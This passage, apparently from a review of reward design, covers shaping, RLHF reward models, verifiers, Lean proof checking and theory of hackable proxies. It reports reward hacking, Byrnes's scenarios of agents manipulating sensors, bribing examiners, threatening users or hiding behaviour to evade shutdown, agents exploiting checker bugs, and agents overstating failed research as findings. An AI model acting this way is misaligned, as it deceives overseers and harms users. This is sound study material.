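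Knox and colleagues checked all nine reward functions against the crash rates of American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk drivers of that age.

All nine were research projects in simulators, and one was a racing game. A low penalty for crashing also doesn't mean that training will produce a reckless car. At the intersection, a safe crossing still earns far more reward than a crash, so a policy that can cross safely earns more by doing so. The weights matter when safety requires a sacrifice, such as a long wait for a gap in traffic.

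A low penalty can also help at the start of training. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

Another proposal is to price every outcome in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent an exchange rate between collisions and kilometres. Governments already do this for some decisions. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a passenger would pay a dollar per kilometre, one death would cancel out 11.6 million kilometres of driving. Other outcomes, such as breaking the law, are harder to price because the penalties include hours in court and time in prison as well as fines. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement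 Learning* (2024) adds that driving depends on the region and the weather, so one set of weights may not suit every journey.

A reward with correct weights can still be wrong if one of its variables is badly chosen. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route that the car completes. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, but Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second. The designer could fix this by rewarding only arrival, but then the car might never learn to drive.

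### Shaping rewards

A reward that comes only at the end gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a robot has to make 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row to reach its goal. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts, and every failure will earn the same reward of zero. Even after a success, the algorithm has to determine which of the many actions contributed to it.

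Designers therefore add shaping rewards for intermediate progress, like the points for killing monsters in NetHack. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers used them. Researchers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes. These rewards usually encourage good driving, but a driver sometimes has to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. The researchers on one racing project noted that their car took poor lines round the track because it always tried to stay in the middle.

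Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. The goal was a kilometre away, too far to reach by luck, so they rewarded the agent for moving towards it but did not initially penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded on the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal and not penalised on the rest.

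Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked a particular form. In that form, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the gain in potential. Suppose the bicycle goes from 100 metres away to 90, then to 80, then back to 100. Its shaping rewards are +10, +10 and −20, which add up to zero. If the designer forgot to charge for the last move, each lap would earn 20 points.

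The same cancellation protects the whole episode. After T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(starting state) remains. All policies start from the same place, so they all gain or lose the same amount, and the best policy without shaping is still the best policy with it.

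*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any change to the reward that does not take this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, except for harmless changes such as doubling every reward. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use such a change safely.

Potential-based shaping gives the learner a first guess about which states are promising, which experience can then correct. Many algorithms estimate the return that will follow each action, starting from arbitrary values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potentials to those initial estimates.

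The guarantee covers only the extra reward, so any fault in the original reward remains. Cancellation can also cause a fault if a designer applies it to something that matters in its own right. The CARLA reward subtracted twice the change in the fraction of the car that was on the pavement. A car therefore lost 2 points by driving fully onto the pavement and regained them by leaving it. Without discounting, it could drive along the pavement for a whole street and have no net penalty once it left.

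Knox and colleagues closely examined eight shaped rewards. None of the papers that used them kept the shaping separate from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that shaping would leave the optimal policy unchanged. When a car drove badly, it is therefore hard to know whether training failed to maximize the reward or maximized a reward that favored bad driving.

### The best reward for a limited learner

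The theorem is about the best possible policy, which a learner with limited time may never find. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward would help such a learner most. They simulated an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. A meal satisfies the agent for one step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness, the score the experimenters cared about. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat.

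They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. For each one, they measured how much fitness the agent accumulated over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, averaged over many lifetimes. The winner was not the fitness score:

| State | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
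| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The important difference is between the first two rows. A hungry agent gets slightly more reward if it isn't thirsty, so it learns to drink before it discovers that drinking leads to food. Singh and colleagues set aside the difference between the last two rows because the agents were so rarely fed.

The size of the thirst penalty mattered a great deal. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst included some penalty for thirst. But some reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent drank too much and ate too little.

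In a second experiment, the food was in boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function penalized hunger less while a box was opening. The agent spent that time opening empty boxes, which looks like play, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

So even a designer who has the true reward may do better to train on a different one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, describe this as giving a limited agent goals that differ from its designer's. But Singh and colleagues could find the best proxy only because they could measure fitness and simulate thousands of lifetimes. A designer who has no true reward to measure can't run that search.

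Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution has done something similar for animals. Reproductive success comes too late to teach an animal what to do next, so evolution made more immediate things rewarding, such as food and exploration. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that animals don't receive points from their environment as players do in a video game, so they have to work out for themselves how good an outcome is. They favour theories in which the brain compares the body's present condition with a desired one and treats any reduction in the gap as a reward. Water is then valuable to a thirsty animal and worth little to one that has drunk its fill, whereas a reward of 1 point per litre would be the same for both.

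People can also overrule their innate reward signals. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that such a signal is evidence that something is valuable, not the thing we pursue. Someone can want a doughnut, read that it contains 600 calories, and want it less. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward is both the evidence and the goal, so the agent has no reason to doubt it.

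### How experts choose rewards

Most designers choose rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and try again. In 2023 Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also done so.

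Designers risk tuning the reward to a particular learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested this on a version of the food-and-water task. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how long each kept the agent fed, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In another test, one reward function produced an average of 232,055 fed steps over all of training with one algorithm and 107 with another. A further 30 runs gave a smaller but still clear difference.

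Thirty people then had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The true score was available and simple, giving 1 point for every step on which the agent was fed. All the algorithms could learn from it directly, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. For 53% of them, an agent that perfectly maximised their final reward function would fail to do the task properly in at least one layout of the grid.

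The main cause was that participants misunderstood what rewards do. In 83% of the sessions, the participant ranked the states by how good they seemed and gave them numbers to match. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Each number seems sensible on its own, but the agent maximises the sum of the rewards it receives over time.

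Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, becomes thirsty and walks back. It earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps. If it stays by the water and keeps drinking, it can earn up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 over the same 28 steps. The best policy under this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants discarded a reward function that, with at least one standard algorithm, worked much better than their final choice. Most of the participants were students, and some counted as experts because they had passed a course, so experienced engineers with more time might do better. But the participants had to choose only four numbers, for a tiny world, and the right answer was available to them.

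### Proxies outside the reward

Trial and error relies on the designer noticing when the agent behaves badly, but the tests for bad behaviour can also be faulty. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand, walk and imitate movements, and found misleading proxies in the reward and in three other parts of the process.

One part of the reward was for matching a commanded speed, but its formula was almost flat near the target. When the command was to stand still, a robot moving at speed v received exp(−v²/0.25), which is 1 at rest and still 0.85 at 0.2 metres per second. Stepping forward made balancing easier, so the robot crept forward. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, which reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

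At another point, Bora removed the penalty for twisting the waist. The waist turned 45 degrees, as far as it would go, and stayed there. Yet this policy had better training statistics than the corrected one. Its average reward was 27.4 instead of 25.7, and the robot fell in 2.8% of cases instead of 5.3%.

The second proxy was in the curriculum, a series of tasks that get harder as the policy improves. To advance in a leg-lifting exercise, the robot had to keep its error, averaged over its joints and over time, below 0.25 radians. It passed this test seven times in a row while keeping both feet on the floor. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or about 1 radian, but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians because the other joints had little to do. If one joint in ten is wrong by 1 radian for 30% of the exercise, it adds only 0.03 radians to the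 average.

The evaluation was also misleading. Bora pushed many copies of the robot to see how often they fell. From one side, a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2 metres per second knocked over only 50%. The copies had all started together, so every push arrived at the same point in their stride, and testing more copies this way would not have revealed the mistake. When Bora varied the timing, 3% of walking robots fell after the weak push and 47% after the strong one, averaged over four directions.

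The final proxy was the movement the robot was supposed to copy. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the foot it stood on, so it would have fallen over. Bora tried seven changes to the reward and other parts of training, but none worked, and the problem was solved by redesigning the pose.

Bora studied one simulated robot in a single training run, so we can't infer how common these errors are. The waist result is still a useful warning, because a designer who looked only at the reward and the number of falls would have kept the wrong policy.

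### Signals already in the world

David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton are optimistic because so many quantities can be measured. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that future systems will learn mainly from their own experience, and that there are already plenty of signals to use as rewards, including profit, exam results, energy consumption, health measurements and "likes", which recommender systems already use. Steven Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that their proposal would fail.

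Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine signals to suit each user's goal, rather than have designers fix one formula in advance. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

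This addresses the problem that the designer of a hand-written reward has to choose the weights before seeing what they do. It also resembles the updating that Marklund and colleagues favoured.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit every signal on the list. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or bribe the Spanish examiner. Choosing among a hundred such signals doesn't help if a powerful agent would do something terrible to maximise any combination of them. An agent could also threaten the user into giving a good satisfaction rating.

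Silver had anticipated part of this objection on DeepMind's podcast. Silver suggested that if a system told to make paperclips began to cause distress, people's feedback would lead it to change course before it covered the world with paperclips. Silver added that the researchers didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that this works only while people can still correct the system. Today, designers can switch off a misbehaving agent and change its reward. A much more capable agent might foresee this and hide its behavior until they could no longer stop it.

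The dispute is therefore largely about how capable the agent is. A fitness app that can only send messages can't reach the paint shaker, and a supervised exam is a reasonable measure of someone's Spanish if the tutor can't contact the examiner. Byrnes accepts that designers can keep fixing rewards for some time and will make impressive products that way. The argument against Silver and Sutton is strongest for the agents they hope to build, which would act freely in the world over long periods. Even for those agents, Byrnes shows only how each signal could be exploited alone, not that every possible combination would be dangerous. One reader of the essay suggested that developers may have to solve much of the problem anyway, because an agent that constantly exploits its reward won't become very capable.

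In a later essay, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that the difficulty affects any reward that depends only on what an observer can see. A penalty for lying, for example, applies only when the lie is detected, so an agent may learn to lie more carefully. Byrnes thinks that human social instincts partly avoid this because the brain also rewards and punishes thoughts, so a person can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody has discovered. Byrnes doesn't yet know how to write such a reward for a machine.

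## Rewards learned from judgements or produced by automatic checks

Designers who train language models usually can't build a reward from measurements, as they would for a car, because no sensor can measure whether an explanation is clear. For some tasks, they collect judgements of answers and train a neural network to predict those judgements. For others, such as mathematics and programming, they write a program that checks the answer.

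### Comparing two answers

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* opens with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different language model. A reader can prefer one of the poems even though neither is correct or incorrect.

Developers collect such preferences by showing a rater a prompt with two answers and asking which is better. For early versions of its model Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Most developers then keep only which answer the rater preferred, so they treat "slightly better" and "far better" the same.

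The records also depend on what the developer asked for. For its model InstructGPT, OpenAI gave raters pages of instructions on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. Lambert describes a typical contract for such data, worth about $500,000, in which the buyer throws away much of the first batches while still working out its goals.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives each answer a single number, r. Developers fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

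P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 2 points gives 88%.

Training fits the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. Suppose the model scores answer A 1 point above answer B, which corresponds to a 73% probability that the rater chooses A. If the rater chose A, training widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.27, the probability the model gave to B. If the rater chose B, training shifts the gap in B's favour by an amount proportional to 0.73. Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns which features of an answer raters tend to prefer, and it can then score answers that no rater has seen.

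Predictions of which answer raters will prefer depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every answer's score for the same prompt changes none of them. A high score means only that raters would probably prefer the answer to a lower-scoring one for that prompt. The answer may still be bad, because raters comparing two bad answers still choose one of them.

The formula also can't distinguish weak preferences from disagreement among raters. A 73% preference for A could mean that every rater is torn but leans towards A, or that 73% of them firmly want A and the rest B. Nor can it represent circular preferences, like those of the three flatmates about the mugs. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, so the formula predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair has a two-to-one majority.

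### Training against the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then uses the reward model to train a policy, the language model that will answer users. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training makes answers that score above average more probable and the others less probable.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the standard objective as

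average score − λ × KL divergence from the original model

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.1 and training has made an answer eight times as probable as it was, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 × log₂(8), or 0.3 points. The penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers on which the reward model learned. It doesn't correct the reward model's errors, which experimenters have seen policies exploit.

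### What the comparisons leave out

RLHF assumes that raters' choices reflect an underlying true reward. Lambert argues that the preferences developers collect, which can change even while a rater is working, meet essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for representing preferences with a utility function. A single score has to cover a response's honesty, tone, format and length, and it also reflects the rater's culture and the design of the rating page.

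Raters also miss flaws they lack the information to detect. Someone who compares two summaries without reading the article can tell which is clearer, but not which omits the main finding. If the rater picks the clearer summary, the reward model learns to reward clarity, and nothing in the data shows that the rater would have chosen differently after reading the article. The problem grows as the policy becomes more capable. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that people find it hard to evaluate the complex behaviour of systems that surpass them.

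### AI judges, principles and rubrics

One response is to have a language model judge instead, which also costs less. In 2022 Bai and colleagues trained an assistant with a reward model that learned helpfulness from people's choices and harmlessness from a language model's choices. Other developers skip the reward model and have a language model score each answer during training. Zhong and colleagues report that AI judges often agree closely with people. That agreement is reassuring where people judge well, but a judge that agrees with human raters also misses the errors they miss.

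Developers can also give the judge written principles, such as that the assistant should not flatter people. A principle states explicitly what even many comparisons would only suggest. The judge must still decide how to weigh honesty against kindness when, for example, someone asks for an opinion of a bad poem they have written for their wedding.

A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) explains, and a judge marks each one. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 4 points for listing the signs of an emergency, 3 for asking the child's age and 2 for a correct dose of medicine. The designer can then see why an answer scored 6, whereas a reward model gives only the score.

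But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of. An answer that meets all three criteria and also recommends useless antibiotics would still score 9 out of 9. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of fault in medical and scientific tasks, where even strong judges using the rubric favoured answers that judges without it rated worse overall. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A designer can add penalties for errors, but has to predict the errors first. *Open Rubric System* (2026) tries to avoid this by having a judge compare answers in pairs and adapt the criteria to each case under general written rules. The designer then depends more on the judge to decide what matters.

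### Accurate reward models that teach badly

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy alone is not enough, because training also depends on how far apart the model's scores are.

A teacher who gives nonsense 0 out of 100 and every sensible essay between 70 and 71 may rank the essays perfectly, but a student who already writes sensible essays learns very little from the marks. A policy has the same difficulty because training compares each answer's score with the average. If all the answers the policy is likely to write have nearly equal scores, none is far enough above average to change the policy much.

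Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

1 / (variance)^(1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They show that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can work quickly if it gives one excellent answer a very high score, even though it ranks nearly everything else wrongly. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, so a single ranking of reward models can mislead.

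The comparisons between reward models assume a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every possible answer, and all the proofs assume exact calculations that real training only estimates. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the idea on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. They also made a copy of the gold reward that kept its ranking but squeezed its scores together. Although this copy ranked every pair correctly, training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did.

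Training on some proxies even worked better than training on the gold reward for the first couple of passes through the data. Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty agents likewise did better on a reward that differed from the true one. Here the advantage was temporary, because with longer training on a proxy the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Accuracy is enough when a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, since the choice depends only on how the answers rank.

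### Programs that check answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy attempts a problem many times, a program called a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The verifier doesn't need a model of anyone's preferences, and nobody has to demonstrate a solution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about reinforcement learning for language models, describes the idea as checking the final result without checking the steps that led to it.

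*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that checking answers with a program removes the errors of a reward model, so the reward can fail only when an incorrect answer passes the check. How often that can happen depends on how much of the goal the program checks.

A format check tests very little of what a request asks for. Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters. A program can find capitals immediately, but it would also pass a lowercase description of a desert.

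Checking the final state of a computer covers more tasks. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes how to build such checks, called verifiers, for agents that operate ordinary software. Each verifier must return 0 for the computer's starting state and 1 for a reference state in which the task is complete. Suppose the task is to copy a folder of photos to a backup drive, and the verifier looks for a folder of that name on the drive. It would return the right value for both states but would also pass an agent that created an empty folder. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a stage that tests verifiers and repairs those that accept the reference state without checking that the instruction was carried out.

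A test suite runs a program on many inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. It checks whether the program works, which is what most users care about, but only on a sample of inputs. A calendar function could pass 200 tests and still fail on 29 February if none of them included that date. The tests also don't measure whether another programmer could understand the code.

An answer matcher can cover the whole goal if the user wants only the answer. For mathematics problems, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, had the policy put its final answer in a box, and a program gave 1 if the answer was equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on how the policy reached the answer, so a lucky guess or two errors that cancelled out earned full reward. This matters if a student wants to learn from the solution. Some developers train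 a reward model to score each step, but Zhong and colleagues report that step labels are expensive and that correctness is hard to define for an intermediate step.

Matching is also less exact outside mathematics because two correct answers may use different words. Yin and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether answers to questions from many subjects matched the reference answers. This check again depends on a neural network, which can be wrong.

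### Proof checkers as near-oracles

A proof checker examines every step as well as the result. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, a proof is computer code, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows.

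Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most people to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof had 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed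 that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. One independently written checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The strongest case that automatic checks restore a reward oracle for part of the world comes from formal proof. The three facts that gave AlphaZero its oracle have close counterparts here. The rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid, and a computer can apply them to any proof a policy might write, however strange. If the designer wants only to establish that a statement is true, an ugly proof is as good as an elegant one. Formal statements also cover far more than a game does, including whether software works.

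The oracle is not quite perfect, because a checker is software and can have bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding the checker's vulnerabilities. Lean's developers investigated such bugs twice in August 2026. Training could reward a policy for exploiting one. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this worry theoretical, having never seen an AI agent attempt such an exploit without being asked.

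Breitner's answer to the bugs was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and a fault in the compiler could still cause an error. De Moura therefore recommends also using a translation of con-leche into another programming language, because the same compiler fault is unlikely to affect both. Both were among the checkers used on the Riemann proof.

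The certification shows how far people can trust the check, not how the AI learned to write proofs. Even a perfect checker can give rewards too rarely for the AI to learn from them, which is the problem that leads designers to use shaping. A policy early in training would score 0 on every attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, so designers need problems that it can sometimes solve.

### The right statement, and a statement worth proving

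A checker can verify whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means what they intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

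That mistake would do little harm in training, because the policy cannot prove a false statement and so would earn no reward. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the designer accidentally required n to be both above 3 and below 2, the statement would be true only because no such n exists, and a trivial proof would earn full reward.

An expert can spot the missing zero in two lines of code, but some formal statements depend on much more code. The Xena post describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to trust because it was already in Mathlib, where experts had checked it.

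A formal proof can also be correct yet cover less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written with AI, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, the code's main theorem was one of the paper's corollaries.

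An automatic checker also can't establish whether a theorem is worth proving. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that language models can solve major problems, but regard solving problems as a proxy for understanding. Famous problems have usually been valuable because people had to develop new ideas to solve them, and a machine can now supply a proof before anyone has those ideas. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value lies in understanding, but replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians can study a machine's proof together, as they already do with human proofs too long for one person to absorb. If so, the proof is still useful, but the checker rewards only the work that comes before understanding.

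### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Designers could accept these limits if training on checkable tasks also made models better at everything else. Yin and colleagues tested whether it does, using a 4-billion-parameter language model. They varied the kind of prompt and the source of the reward, and kept the learning algorithm and the number of prompts the same.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
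|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The first two scores are percentages of problems solved. The last is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for answer length.

Training on mathematics improved conversation, but by less than half as much as the reward model did. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable problems, from many subjects, scored 30.3, which didn't close the gap. Using the reward model on mathematics prompts raised the score only to 34.3, so doing well at conversation required both suitable prompts and a suitable reward. In the other direction, a model trained only on conversation, without reference answers, became nearly as good at mathematics as one trained on mathematics.

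The conversation score is also a proxy. The reward model was trained on human preferences, and the AI judge may reflect some of those preferences, which would exaggerate the reward model's advantage. A second judge gave lower scores but still ranked the reward model above the verifier, at 21.9 to 8.9. The gap also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model. But Yin and colleagues tested only single replies, so their results may not apply to larger models working on long tasks.

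Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied a much harder kind of open-ended work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each and $3,000 to spend on the language model, with extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had dismissed promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as substantial findings.

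In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite this study to argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The study is good evidence of a gap, although it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing growth would require similar tests over time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

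The study also doesn't show that a lack of feedback caused the failures. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, who rejected every version and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly added caveats and kept the same research design.

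## Theory: when raising a proxy lowers the true reward

Formulas, reward models and verifiers all leave something out. An omission does no harm if every change that raises the proxy reward also raises the true reward or leaves it unchanged. Theorists have worked out how rarely a proxy meets that standard, how much true reward an agent can lose when the proxy falls short, and which kinds of error do the most damage. Their results mostly concern the policies that exist or that a perfect optimiser would choose. Whether training would find those policies is a separate question.

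### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J is the expected return of a policy, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same value when one is better under the true reward.

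Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning them is worth 1, 2 and 3 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a true return of 3 and a proxy return of 0. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises to 1 and its true return falls to 1.

Some omissions seem harmless. Suppose that each room is worth 1 and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. To raise its proxy return, the robot has to clean at least one more of the other rooms. That adds at least 1 to the true reward, and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true reward can't fall. But if the proxy leaves out the bedroom too, the robot can raise its proxy return by cleaning the attic instead of the kitchen and bedroom, which lowers the true reward by 1.

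Ignoring differences between rooms has similar effects. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone. As a rough rule, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail the proxy includes.

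### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The omission above is harmless only if the robot must clean the same whole rooms every day. Suppose it can also decide at random each day whether to clean a room. If it cleans only the attic, on half of all days, its average proxy and true returns are both 0.5. If it cleans only the kitchen, every day, its proxy return is 0 and its true return is 1. The proxy ranks the first policy higher even though its true return is lower, so the proxy and true reward form a hackable pair.

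Skalse and colleagues consider all policies, including those that choose actions at random, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. They prove that a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

The reason is that return is linear in visit counts. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counted for less. The policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of

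R(s, a) × F(s, a)

We can picture each policy as a point on a map whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward function is then a flat, tilted surface above the map, and its height at each point is the return. If two surfaces tilt in exactly the same direction, they rank all policies the same way. If their directions differ even slightly, we can move across the map in a direction that is uphill on one and downhill on the other. A policy that chooses at random can change its probabilities by tiny amounts, so there are policies in every direction around it, including some with a higher return under one reward function and a lower return under the other.

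The same argument applies to any set of policies in which some policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The policies within any given margin of the best proxy return form such a set, so the theorem holds even if a designer considers only the policies with a high proxy return, which are the ones training should find. It also holds for policies that nearly always choose the same action in the same state.

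The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, because there are gaps between the points. The robot that could only clean whole rooms had eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal. The theorem also does not apply to some infinite sets, such as certain sets containing one policy and all the mixtures of two others.

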